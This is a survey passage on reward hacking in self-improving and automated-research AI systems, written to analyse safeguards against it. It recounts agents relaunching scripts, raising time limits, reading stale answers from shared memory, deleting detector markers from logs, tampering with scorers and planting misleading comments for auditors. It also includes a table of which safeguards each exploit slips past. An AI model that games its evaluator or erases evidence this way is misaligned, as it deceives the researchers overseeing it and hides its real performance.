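Most exploits in automated research did not need open-ended search. The AI Scientist's time-limit edit was a single change to one script. METR's kernel-writing agent encountered the same memory fault as the AI CUDA Engineer. STOP kept only one improver at a time, and its sandbox bypasses appeared in first rewrites. GenProg's objective was a count of passed tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine used an open-ended archive, but node 114 was only two edits from the original agent, close enough for many simpler searches to reach. The system's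 score was also meant to measure directly what the designers wanted.

Tierra, an artificial world from 1990, is a better example of what open-endedness adds. Its self-copying programs shared a computer's memory and succeeded only by surviving and replicating. Parasites soon evolved that had no copying code and ran their neighbours' code instead. Other programs then evolved that captured processor time from the parasites and used it to copy themselves. These strategies depended on the other programs present, so inspecting one program in isolation would not have revealed them. Self-improving agents could produce something similar if they read, copied and competed with one another, but none of the three Sakana AI cases involved that.

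Ecoffet and colleagues also propose a way to measure predictability. Researchers would run a search for a while, make several copies of its state and continue each copy with different random choices. With the Darwin Gödel Machine, they could restart the hallucination experiment 20 times from a point before node 114. If 18 of the runs disabled the detector in different ways, the kind of exploit would be predictable even though the specific edit was not. If only one run disabled it, node 114 would be closer to an accident.

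### A program that defeats any general checker

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic checker can reliably approve only real improvements for every possible program. Such a checker would let builders block exploits they couldn't predict.

The checker must always finish with a verdict, be sound (never approve a change that isn't an improvement), and be complete (never reject a change that is). Soundness or completeness is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that approves everything is complete. Requiring proof makes the Gödel machine sound, but it also makes the machine miss infinitely many real improvements.

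To show that no checker can have all three properties, Moser and colleagues use a very simple goal. A program scores 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1 when given the input 0, and otherwise it scores 0. The current program prints 0, so its score is 0. Now suppose that a perfect checker exists, and consider a candidate with these instructions:

1. Run the checker on a proposal to replace the current program with this candidate.
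2. If the checker approves, print 0.
3. If the checker rejects, print 1.

If the checker approves the candidate, the candidate prints 0 and is not an improvement, so the checker is not sound. If the checker rejects the candidate, the candidate prints 1 and is an improvement, so the checker is not complete. The checker is wrong in both cases, so no perfect checker exists.

One step in this argument looks suspicious. To run the checker on itself, the candidate needs its own complete code, and a program that contained a full copy of itself would seem to need another copy inside that one, and so on for ever. The mathematician Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem solves the problem. An English sentence can illustrate the trick:

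Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction writes out all of it, even though it contains only a description of part of itself and a rule for rebuilding the rest. A program can reproduce its own code in the same way.

More exactly, the theorem guarantees that for any computable procedure f that turns one program into another, some program q behaves the same way as f(q). Here, f turns any program p into one that runs the checker on p and does the opposite of the verdict. So some program q does the opposite of the checker's verdict on q.

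The result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which rules out a general method for deciding non-trivial questions about what programs do. Moser and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no new technique, but their proof constructs the program that defeats the checker. They also extend the proof to an apparently easier task, in which the checker only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one. One program on their list prints 0 if the checker picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and the rest are copies of the current program. The checker therefore either picks a program that is no better than the current one or misses the only improvement.

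The theorem also applies to checkers that make random choices. If a checker flipped coins and was wrong at most a third of the time, another program could run it on every possible sequence of flips and take the majority verdict. That program would be a perfect checker, which cannot exist. Hiding the checker's code may stop an opponent from building the bad candidate, but the candidate still exists. The theorem does not cover a checker that consults a person, because the person is not part of the program.

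### How limits make checking possible

The proof depends on programs that may run for any length of time. Moser and colleagues show that the problem goes away if a builder limits how long each candidate may run, how many candidates there are, and how long it takes to generate each one. The goal also changes so that a program scores 1 only if it prints 1 within the time limit.

The checker can then try every candidate. With 80 candidates and a limit of a million steps per program, simulating the current program and all the candidates takes at most 81 million steps, plus the time needed to generate the candidates. The checker returns the first candidate that scores higher than the current program, or reports that there is none. It always finishes and never picks a candidate that fails to raise the limited score. If all the candidates arrive in time, it also finds an improvement whenever there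 is one among them.

The contrary candidate no longer works, because it has to run the checker before it can do the opposite. The checker takes more than a million steps, since simulating candidates for a million steps is only part of the check. So the candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

### Whether the theorem limits real loops

Automated research loops have time limits and finite budgets, so they are among the systems for which checking is possible. Moser and colleagues agree, and write that they are not claiming that any particular system is broken. None of the known Sakana AI exploits used a program that ran its own checker, so the theorem doesn't explain those exploits or show that builders could not have prevented them.

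The guarantee for limited programs covers only the score that the checker computes. Returning the empty list raises the score on a weak sorting test, so a checker with this guarantee would approve it.

The guarantee also assumes that the checker measures each candidate correctly. In the proof, the checker simulates the candidate step by step, and the candidate cannot interfere with the simulation. Real evaluators often lack that separation. The AI CUDA Engineer's kernels shared memory with the reference answer, and node 114 wrote the log that its detector read. Both exploits occurred in setups that did not meet the theorem's conditions, and better isolation could have prevented them.

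A finite check can also be too large to carry out. A list of ten 32-bit numbers has about 10^96 possible values, so nobody could test a sorting program on all of them. A builder has to test a sample, and the program may behave differently on lists outside that sample.

Ofria's organisms show how that can happen without Kleene's construction. They only responded to inputs that occurred in the test, without running the test or working out its verdict. This takes very little computing time, so a time limit would not have stopped them. Similarly, Moser and colleagues point out that an automated research system that learns to predict its reviewer can aim for approval instead of real improvement, even if it never sees the reviewer's code.

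The theorem still allows stronger guarantees about narrower questions. No checker can handle every program, but a builder can accept only the kinds of program a checker can handle, or require a proof of one specific property, as in the interval check on AlphaEvolve's functions.

Even a correct checker can approve a series of changes that makes a system worse. Moser and colleagues prove this with programs that face a set of tasks under a time limit. In each round, the new program solves one more task quickly but gives up on another that it used to solve slowly. With ten tasks, the scores look like this:

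| Round | Solved within the limit | Solved eventually | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Here "solved eventually" counts only the tasks that take longer than the limit. The checker approves every change because the first column of scores rises from 0 to 5, even though the total falls from 10 to 5. Whether that is a loss depends on what the designer wants. Someone who needs quick answers might prefer the final program, but if the limit was there only to save computing time, the loop has halved the program's ability. An occasional test with a longer limit would reveal the loss. Moser and colleagues leave open how fast the damage could grow if the system adapted to the timing of those tests.

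## Design lessons and how well they have been tested

Builders who cannot predict exactly which edits an agent will make can still limit what those edits can do and make bad ones easier to find. The teams behind the AI Scientist, the Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve have all published advice on this, but little of it has been tested by comparing runs with and without the safeguard. The main exception is moving the scoring code out of an agent's reach, the effect of which two researchers at the University of Waterloo have measured.

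### Four bad edits in one loop

In the earlier example of the loop that speeds up a sorting program, with its 15-second cut-off, the evaluator now compares each output with that of a trusted reference program. The agent may also edit its own harness, including the code that logs a marker whenever a test really runs. A detector searches the model's text for copied markers, which indicate that the model invented a test.

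Suppose that four edits appear during a long run, each modelled on an earlier episode:

- The script's last line starts the script again, as in the AI Scientist.
- The edit raises the cut-off from 15 seconds to 60, as the AI Scientist tried to do with its own limit.
- The program asks for an empty block of memory, writes nothing to it, and so returns the answer that the reference left there, as in the AI CUDA Engineer.
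- The edit rewrites the log without the markers, as node 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine did.

These edits act on different things (the operating system, a setting, shared memory and the agent's own records), so a safeguard that stops one may have no effect on another.

### Containers and outside limits

After the relaunch, the terabyte of checkpoints and the time-limit edits, the AI Scientist's builders recommended that anyone running the system sandbox it strictly, with a container (an isolated environment with its own files and processes), no internet access except to Semantic Scholar, and a limit on storage. Sakana AI wrote that sandboxing could mitigate both the relaunch and the longer time limit. This was a sensible inference from what had gone wrong, but the builders published no comparison showing how well sandboxing worked.

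In the sorting loop, a container that caps the number of processes stops the relaunched copies from multiplying. A time limit also helps if it covers the copies. If the evaluator stops only the process it started, any copies that process launched can keep running. Stopping the whole container ends them all.

A container does not stop the agent from lengthening the time limit if the limit is set in the script. The timer has to run outside the container, where the script cannot reach it. A container also does not prevent the other two edits, because the reference and the candidate share memory inside it and the log belongs to the agent. Node 114 is direct evidence of this. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes with strict time and resource limits and limited network access, and the agent still removed the markers. They had designed the sandbox to protect the host computer, not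 the score. Even with the sandbox, they warn on the page that hosts their code that model-written code "may still behave destructively" because of limits in the models' capability or alignment.

The advice about storage has some independent support. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) describes a preliminary run in which the smallest model got into a loop and filled the disk. The researchers then made most of the file system read-only and capped two temporary folders at 8 and 2 gigabytes. The accident resembles the AI Scientist's problem with checkpoints, and a loop is a more likely cause than a deliberate attempt to get more storage.

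### Google's checks on code

Google Cloud gives AlphaEvolve's users a more detailed checklist but no figures on how well any item works. Two of the checks examine the code itself. One searches a program's syntax tree (a structured representation of its source code) for forbidden items, such as the Python module os, which interacts with the operating system, and exec, which runs text as code. A program that contains any forbidden item gets no score. The other check confirms that nothing outside the evolve block has changed.

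Banning os would catch a relaunch like the AI Scientist's, which used os.system, as a screenshot in Dharna and colleagues' collection shows. The ban would miss the change of the limit from 15 to 60 and the other two edits, because none of them requires forbidden code. Checking the surrounding code would block changes to the limit and the log if the designers keep both outside the evolve block, but it would allow a relaunch line inside the block.

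Both checks can also block legitimate work. Python programs often use os to create folders, and the fault that the AI Scientist repaired was a missing results folder. In a self-improving agent, the logging code may be part of what the designers want to improve. The ancestors of node 96, the partial success in the hallucination experiment, began by improving their logging. A rule against changing that code would have blocked those ancestors as well as node 114.

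A list of forbidden items can also miss tricks that its writers did not foresee. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, told Dharna and colleagues about the tricks the team had seen. Programs altered their own inputs and global variables, and guessed the names of functions in imported libraries. FunSearch even found where the correct answer was stored in memory and changed it to make it easier to match. This went further than the AI CUDA Engineer's kernels, which inherited a correct answer but did not change it. Google's list includes getattr and setattr, which let a program read or change parts of an object by name, so it would block some routes to such tricks but probably not all.

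Google Cloud recommends running each program twice on the same input and requiring identical output, to catch programs that exploit randomness. Whether this also catches a program that returns a stale answer from reused memory depends on how the evaluator handles the first output. If the evaluator keeps that output in place during the second run, the program has to use a different block of memory, which probably holds something else, so the outputs differ. If the evaluator copies the output and frees its block, the program can receive the same block again and return the same stale answer twice.

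A check for suspiciously short runs is more dependable here. According to the guidance, a program that finishes within microseconds has probably hard-coded its answer. A program that writes nothing can finish about that fast, but sorting a million numbers on one processor core takes longer than a few microseconds. Some legitimate GPU kernels finish in microseconds, so the threshold has to suit the task.

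### Penalties and written rules

Google Cloud also warns that when a score has several parts, a loop may raise one that is easy to improve without improving the rest. The company recommends lowering that part's weight and expecting two or three trial runs before the weights are right.

A similar problem arises when designers subtract a penalty for breaking a constraint. Suppose the sorting loop's score is now

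score = speed-up − w × (gigabytes of memory over the limit)

where w is the weight of the penalty. An honest program runs 2.5 times faster than the original within the limit and scores 2.5. Another runs 6 times faster but uses 3 gigabytes too many. With w = 1 it scores 3 and wins, and with w = 2 it scores 0.

Google advises raising w substantially and, if the problem persists, stating in the task description that solutions breaking the constraint are invalid regardless of score. The second step seems weak on the available evidence. A written warning did not reduce sandbox bypasses in STOP, and node 114 removed the markers despite an instruction about them. An evaluator that rejects solutions that break the constraint does not depend on the model following the instruction.

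### Fixed seeds and held-out tests

Google Cloud recommends fixed random seeds as a defence against candidates that exploit the evaluator. A random seed is the number from which a computer generates a sequence of random choices. With a fixed seed, every candidate gets the same test lists, so a difference in score is less likely to come from an easier test, and other people can repeat the evaluation.

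However, a fixed seed also gives the loop an unchanging test to overfit. Suppose the test is one list of 1,000 numbers, each drawn at random from the whole numbers up to a million. The chance that no number appears twice is about 61 per cent. If the fixed seed happens to produce such a list, a faulty program that discards duplicates will pass in every cycle. With a fresh list each time, its chance of passing ten tests in a row is

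0.61¹⁰ ≈ 0.007

or less than 1 per cent. Fresh lists have their own cost, because scores then vary with the luck of the draw and a loop may select a program that had an easy list.

The guidance combines fixed seeds with testing the winning programs on held-out data after the experiment. That test should catch the program that discards duplicates, if it includes enough lists. It works less well against the four bad edits. It exposes the program that needs 18 seconds if it applies the original 15-second cut-off. But new data does not expose the reused memory if the evaluator still runs the reference first, because the reference again leaves the answer in memory. New tasks do not expose the missing markers either, if the same detector judges them.

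A test after the experiment also comes too late to guide the search. It can reject a bad winning program, but the loop may already have used most of its budget refining it. AIDE² avoids this by using private scores throughout the search, at the risk of overfitting to them.

### Hidden scoring code

Google Cloud also advises putting the scoring logic in a separate file that the model cannot see. Zhang and colleagues did much the same in the hallucination experiment, because they had found that objective hacking occurred "more frequently" when the agents could see the checking functions. They do not report the rates or how many runs they compared, so the difference could be large or only a few cases.

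Hiding the checking code makes most sense against an agent that would study a check in order to beat it, and offers little protection against an edit that defeats the check by accident. A programmer can forget to write an output, or tidy up a log, without knowing anything about the scoring. Node 114 appeared even though the checking functions were hidden.

An honest agent also learns less when the tests are hidden. Suppose a sorting program fails only on lists with negative numbers. A model that can read the failed test will probably find the fault quickly. A model that sees only a score of zero has to guess among many possible causes, and each guess takes another run. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues showed the private tests to the model that proposed improvements, accepting the risk that it would exploit them.

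### A part the agent cannot change

Zhang and colleagues suggest in passing that a self-improving system could include an unmodifiable part able to evaluate and halt the rest, to help the system keep its safety principles as it rewrites itself. They did not build such a part, although Lenat had used a related idea earlier in Eurisko, which had a protected "meta-level".

Zhang and colleagues say they kept the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive and its rule for choosing parents fixed because their computing budget was limited, although this may look like the same kind of safeguard. Evolving them as well could have required exponentially more computation. They list an editable version as future work. The later HyperAgents paper, by an overlapping team, gives preventing gaming as a reason for fixing parts of the system.

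In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) tested a simpler protection, a locked evaluator. They gave language-model agents small machine learning projects, such as predicting credit risk or classifying images, and let them rewrite any file, including the scoring script. In the locked condition, the researchers replaced the agent's own score with one calculated by a clean copy of the scoring code kept outside the project.

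The first experiment used a scripted attacker that always tried both to alter the scorer and to read the test data during training. Without protection, both attacks succeeded in all 120 episodes for each model. Locking the evaluator stopped the attacker from altering the scorer but not from reading the test data. Denying access to the test data stopped only the reading. Using both protections together stopped both attacks.

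The researchers then gave agents an ordinary instruction to improve the metric. These agents tampered with the scorer in half of their episodes and never tried to read the test data. None of the tampering succeeded when the evaluator was locked. Median running time rose by about 25 to 31 per cent, although full protection added only about 2 per cent in control runs where the agent changed nothing.

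The fall to zero was close to guaranteed, because the locked condition discards whatever score the agent's script reports. The rate of tampering and the overhead of protection are more informative, but the rate is hard to interpret. It was 0.5 for both language models, with equal numbers of episodes from two agent designs. The rate would be the same if one design always edited the scorer and the other never did, so it does not establish a general tendency to cheat half the time. The language models were also small enough to run on a single graphics card. Each episode started with a fresh copy of the project, so the study does not cover loops in which later agents inherit an edit.

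In the sorting loop, a locked evaluator stops the agent from extending the time limit if the evaluator holds the timer, and from removing the markers if it also writes the log. Reusing memory changes no file, so the evaluator prevents that exploit only if it runs the candidate in separate or freshly overwritten memory. Locking the evaluator doesn't help when the test itself is weak. *BenchShield* (2026), which describes a tool for automatically checking a benchmark's boundaries, notes that a run may respect every declared boundary and still exploit a poor criterion for success. For example, a sorting program can pass a weak test by returning an empty list.

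### Reading the lineage

Zhang and colleagues count the archive as a safeguard because it records every agent's ancestry and code changes. A person can use this record to trace a fault to the edit that introduced it and go back to an earlier version.

The record does not by itself prevent tampering. The builders write that they actively monitored code changes, but also that the system evaluated its modifications without human intervention, so nobody had to approve an edit before a later agent could inherit it. If any of the early edits that Wang and colleagues traced to the final agents were genuine tampering, they went uncorrected for the rest of the run.

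The AI Scientist's builders, looking back on the project in 2026, told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts were "easy to spot and patch" at current levels of capability. That is true of a script that crashes by endlessly starting itself, but less true of a short edit inside a long and mostly useful change. Even good automatic auditors missed some of the tampering that Wang and colleagues planted.

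Cost is no longer a strong reason to leave a lineage unreviewed. At the rates Wang and colleagues report for their test set, their cheap auditor could review all 80 changes in a Darwin Gödel Machine run for about 35 cents, and their most expensive one for about $11. People would still have to sort the real problems from the false alarms.

Comments in code can also mislead an automatic auditor. Dharna and colleagues describe ACES, in which one language model writes programming puzzles and another labels the skills that each puzzle requires. The first model began adding comments that listed complex skills to simple scripts that didn't require them, and the second included those skills in its labels. The researchers solved the problem by showing the second model only the code. The same precaution might help with an edit like node 114's, in which a comment described removing the markers as a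 move to a "structured format". Without the comment, an auditor would have less reason to accept the change as a cleanup.

### The safeguards compared

The following table shows how each safeguard, used alone, would work against the four edits. The verdicts follow from how the edits work, not from an experiment.

| Safeguard | Relaunching script | Longer time limit | Reused memory | Removed markers |
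|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container with a process cap | Prevents runaway copies | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Timer outside the script | Stops it, if the timer covers the copies | Prevents | Misses | Misses |
| Ban on forbidden code | Prevents | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Check for unchanged surroundings | Misses | Prevents, if the limit is outside the editable part | Misses | Prevents, if the logging code is outside the editable part |
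| Fixed seed | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Two runs on the same input | Misses | Misses | May reveal | Misses |
| Check for very short runs | Misses | Misses | Reveals | Misses |
| Held-out test | Misses | Reveals, if it uses the original limit | Misses, if the reference runs first | Misses, if it uses the same detector |
| Hidden scoring code | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Locked evaluator with its own timer, memory and log | Stops it, if the evaluator can halt every copy | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
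| Recorded lineage | Reveals, if someone reads it | Reveals, if someone reads it | May miss | Reveals, if someone reads it |

The fixed seed does not help here because it addresses unfair or unrepeatable comparisons. The reused memory gets past most of the other safeguards because the faulty program can look complete and needs no forbidden access. The locked evaluator works best, but only if it also controls the timer, the memory and the log as well as the scoring formula, which is demanding. For a self-improving agent, this means making more of the harness impossible for the agent to modify.

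### What later systems adopted

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a successor that needs no human-written template. The system explores many versions of an experiment as a branching tree and builds on the best ones. In a 2026 journal article covering both systems, Lu and colleagues explain that a language model chooses which working version to extend, partly by its performance figures. Selection therefore matters more than in the original AI Scientist, and so do any faults in those figures.

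Judging by what they have published, the builders adopted only part of their own 2024 advice. The newer system limits each experiment to one hour, down from two in the template-based system, and the supplement describes a separate working folder for each run. The article's main text and methods don't mention a container or any limit on storage or network access. The newer system also writes code to download datasets from Hugging Face's public collection, so it needs more internet access than the single exception the builders recommended.

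Some of the original pressure to remove obstacles may remain. When a run ends in an error, the system marks that version as "buggy" and may later ask a model to repair it. If a time-out counts as an error, the system may again present the time limit to the model as a fault to fix. However, the system reruns experiments with different random seeds and reports the average and spread, which makes a lucky result easier to recognise.

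*AutoResearchClaw* (2026), another automated research system, comes much closer to the 2024 advice. It runs each experiment in a fresh container, which it then removes. By default, the system has network access while it installs software and downloads data, including public datasets, but turns it off before the experiment starts. The system also rejects code that calls os.system or imports a library outside an approved list, so it would have blocked the AI Scientist's relaunch and many unfamiliar libraries.

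Its stated limits cover memory and running time (5 to 10 minutes by default) but not disk space. A program that saved a gigabyte of checkpoints every second could still write 600 gigabytes in 10 minutes.

Follow-up work on the other two Sakana AI systems focused more on evaluation. The AI CUDA Engineer's team built robust-kbench, which has more varied tests. HyperAgents, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, protected its evaluator but, like its predecessor, still let the agents edit their own logging.
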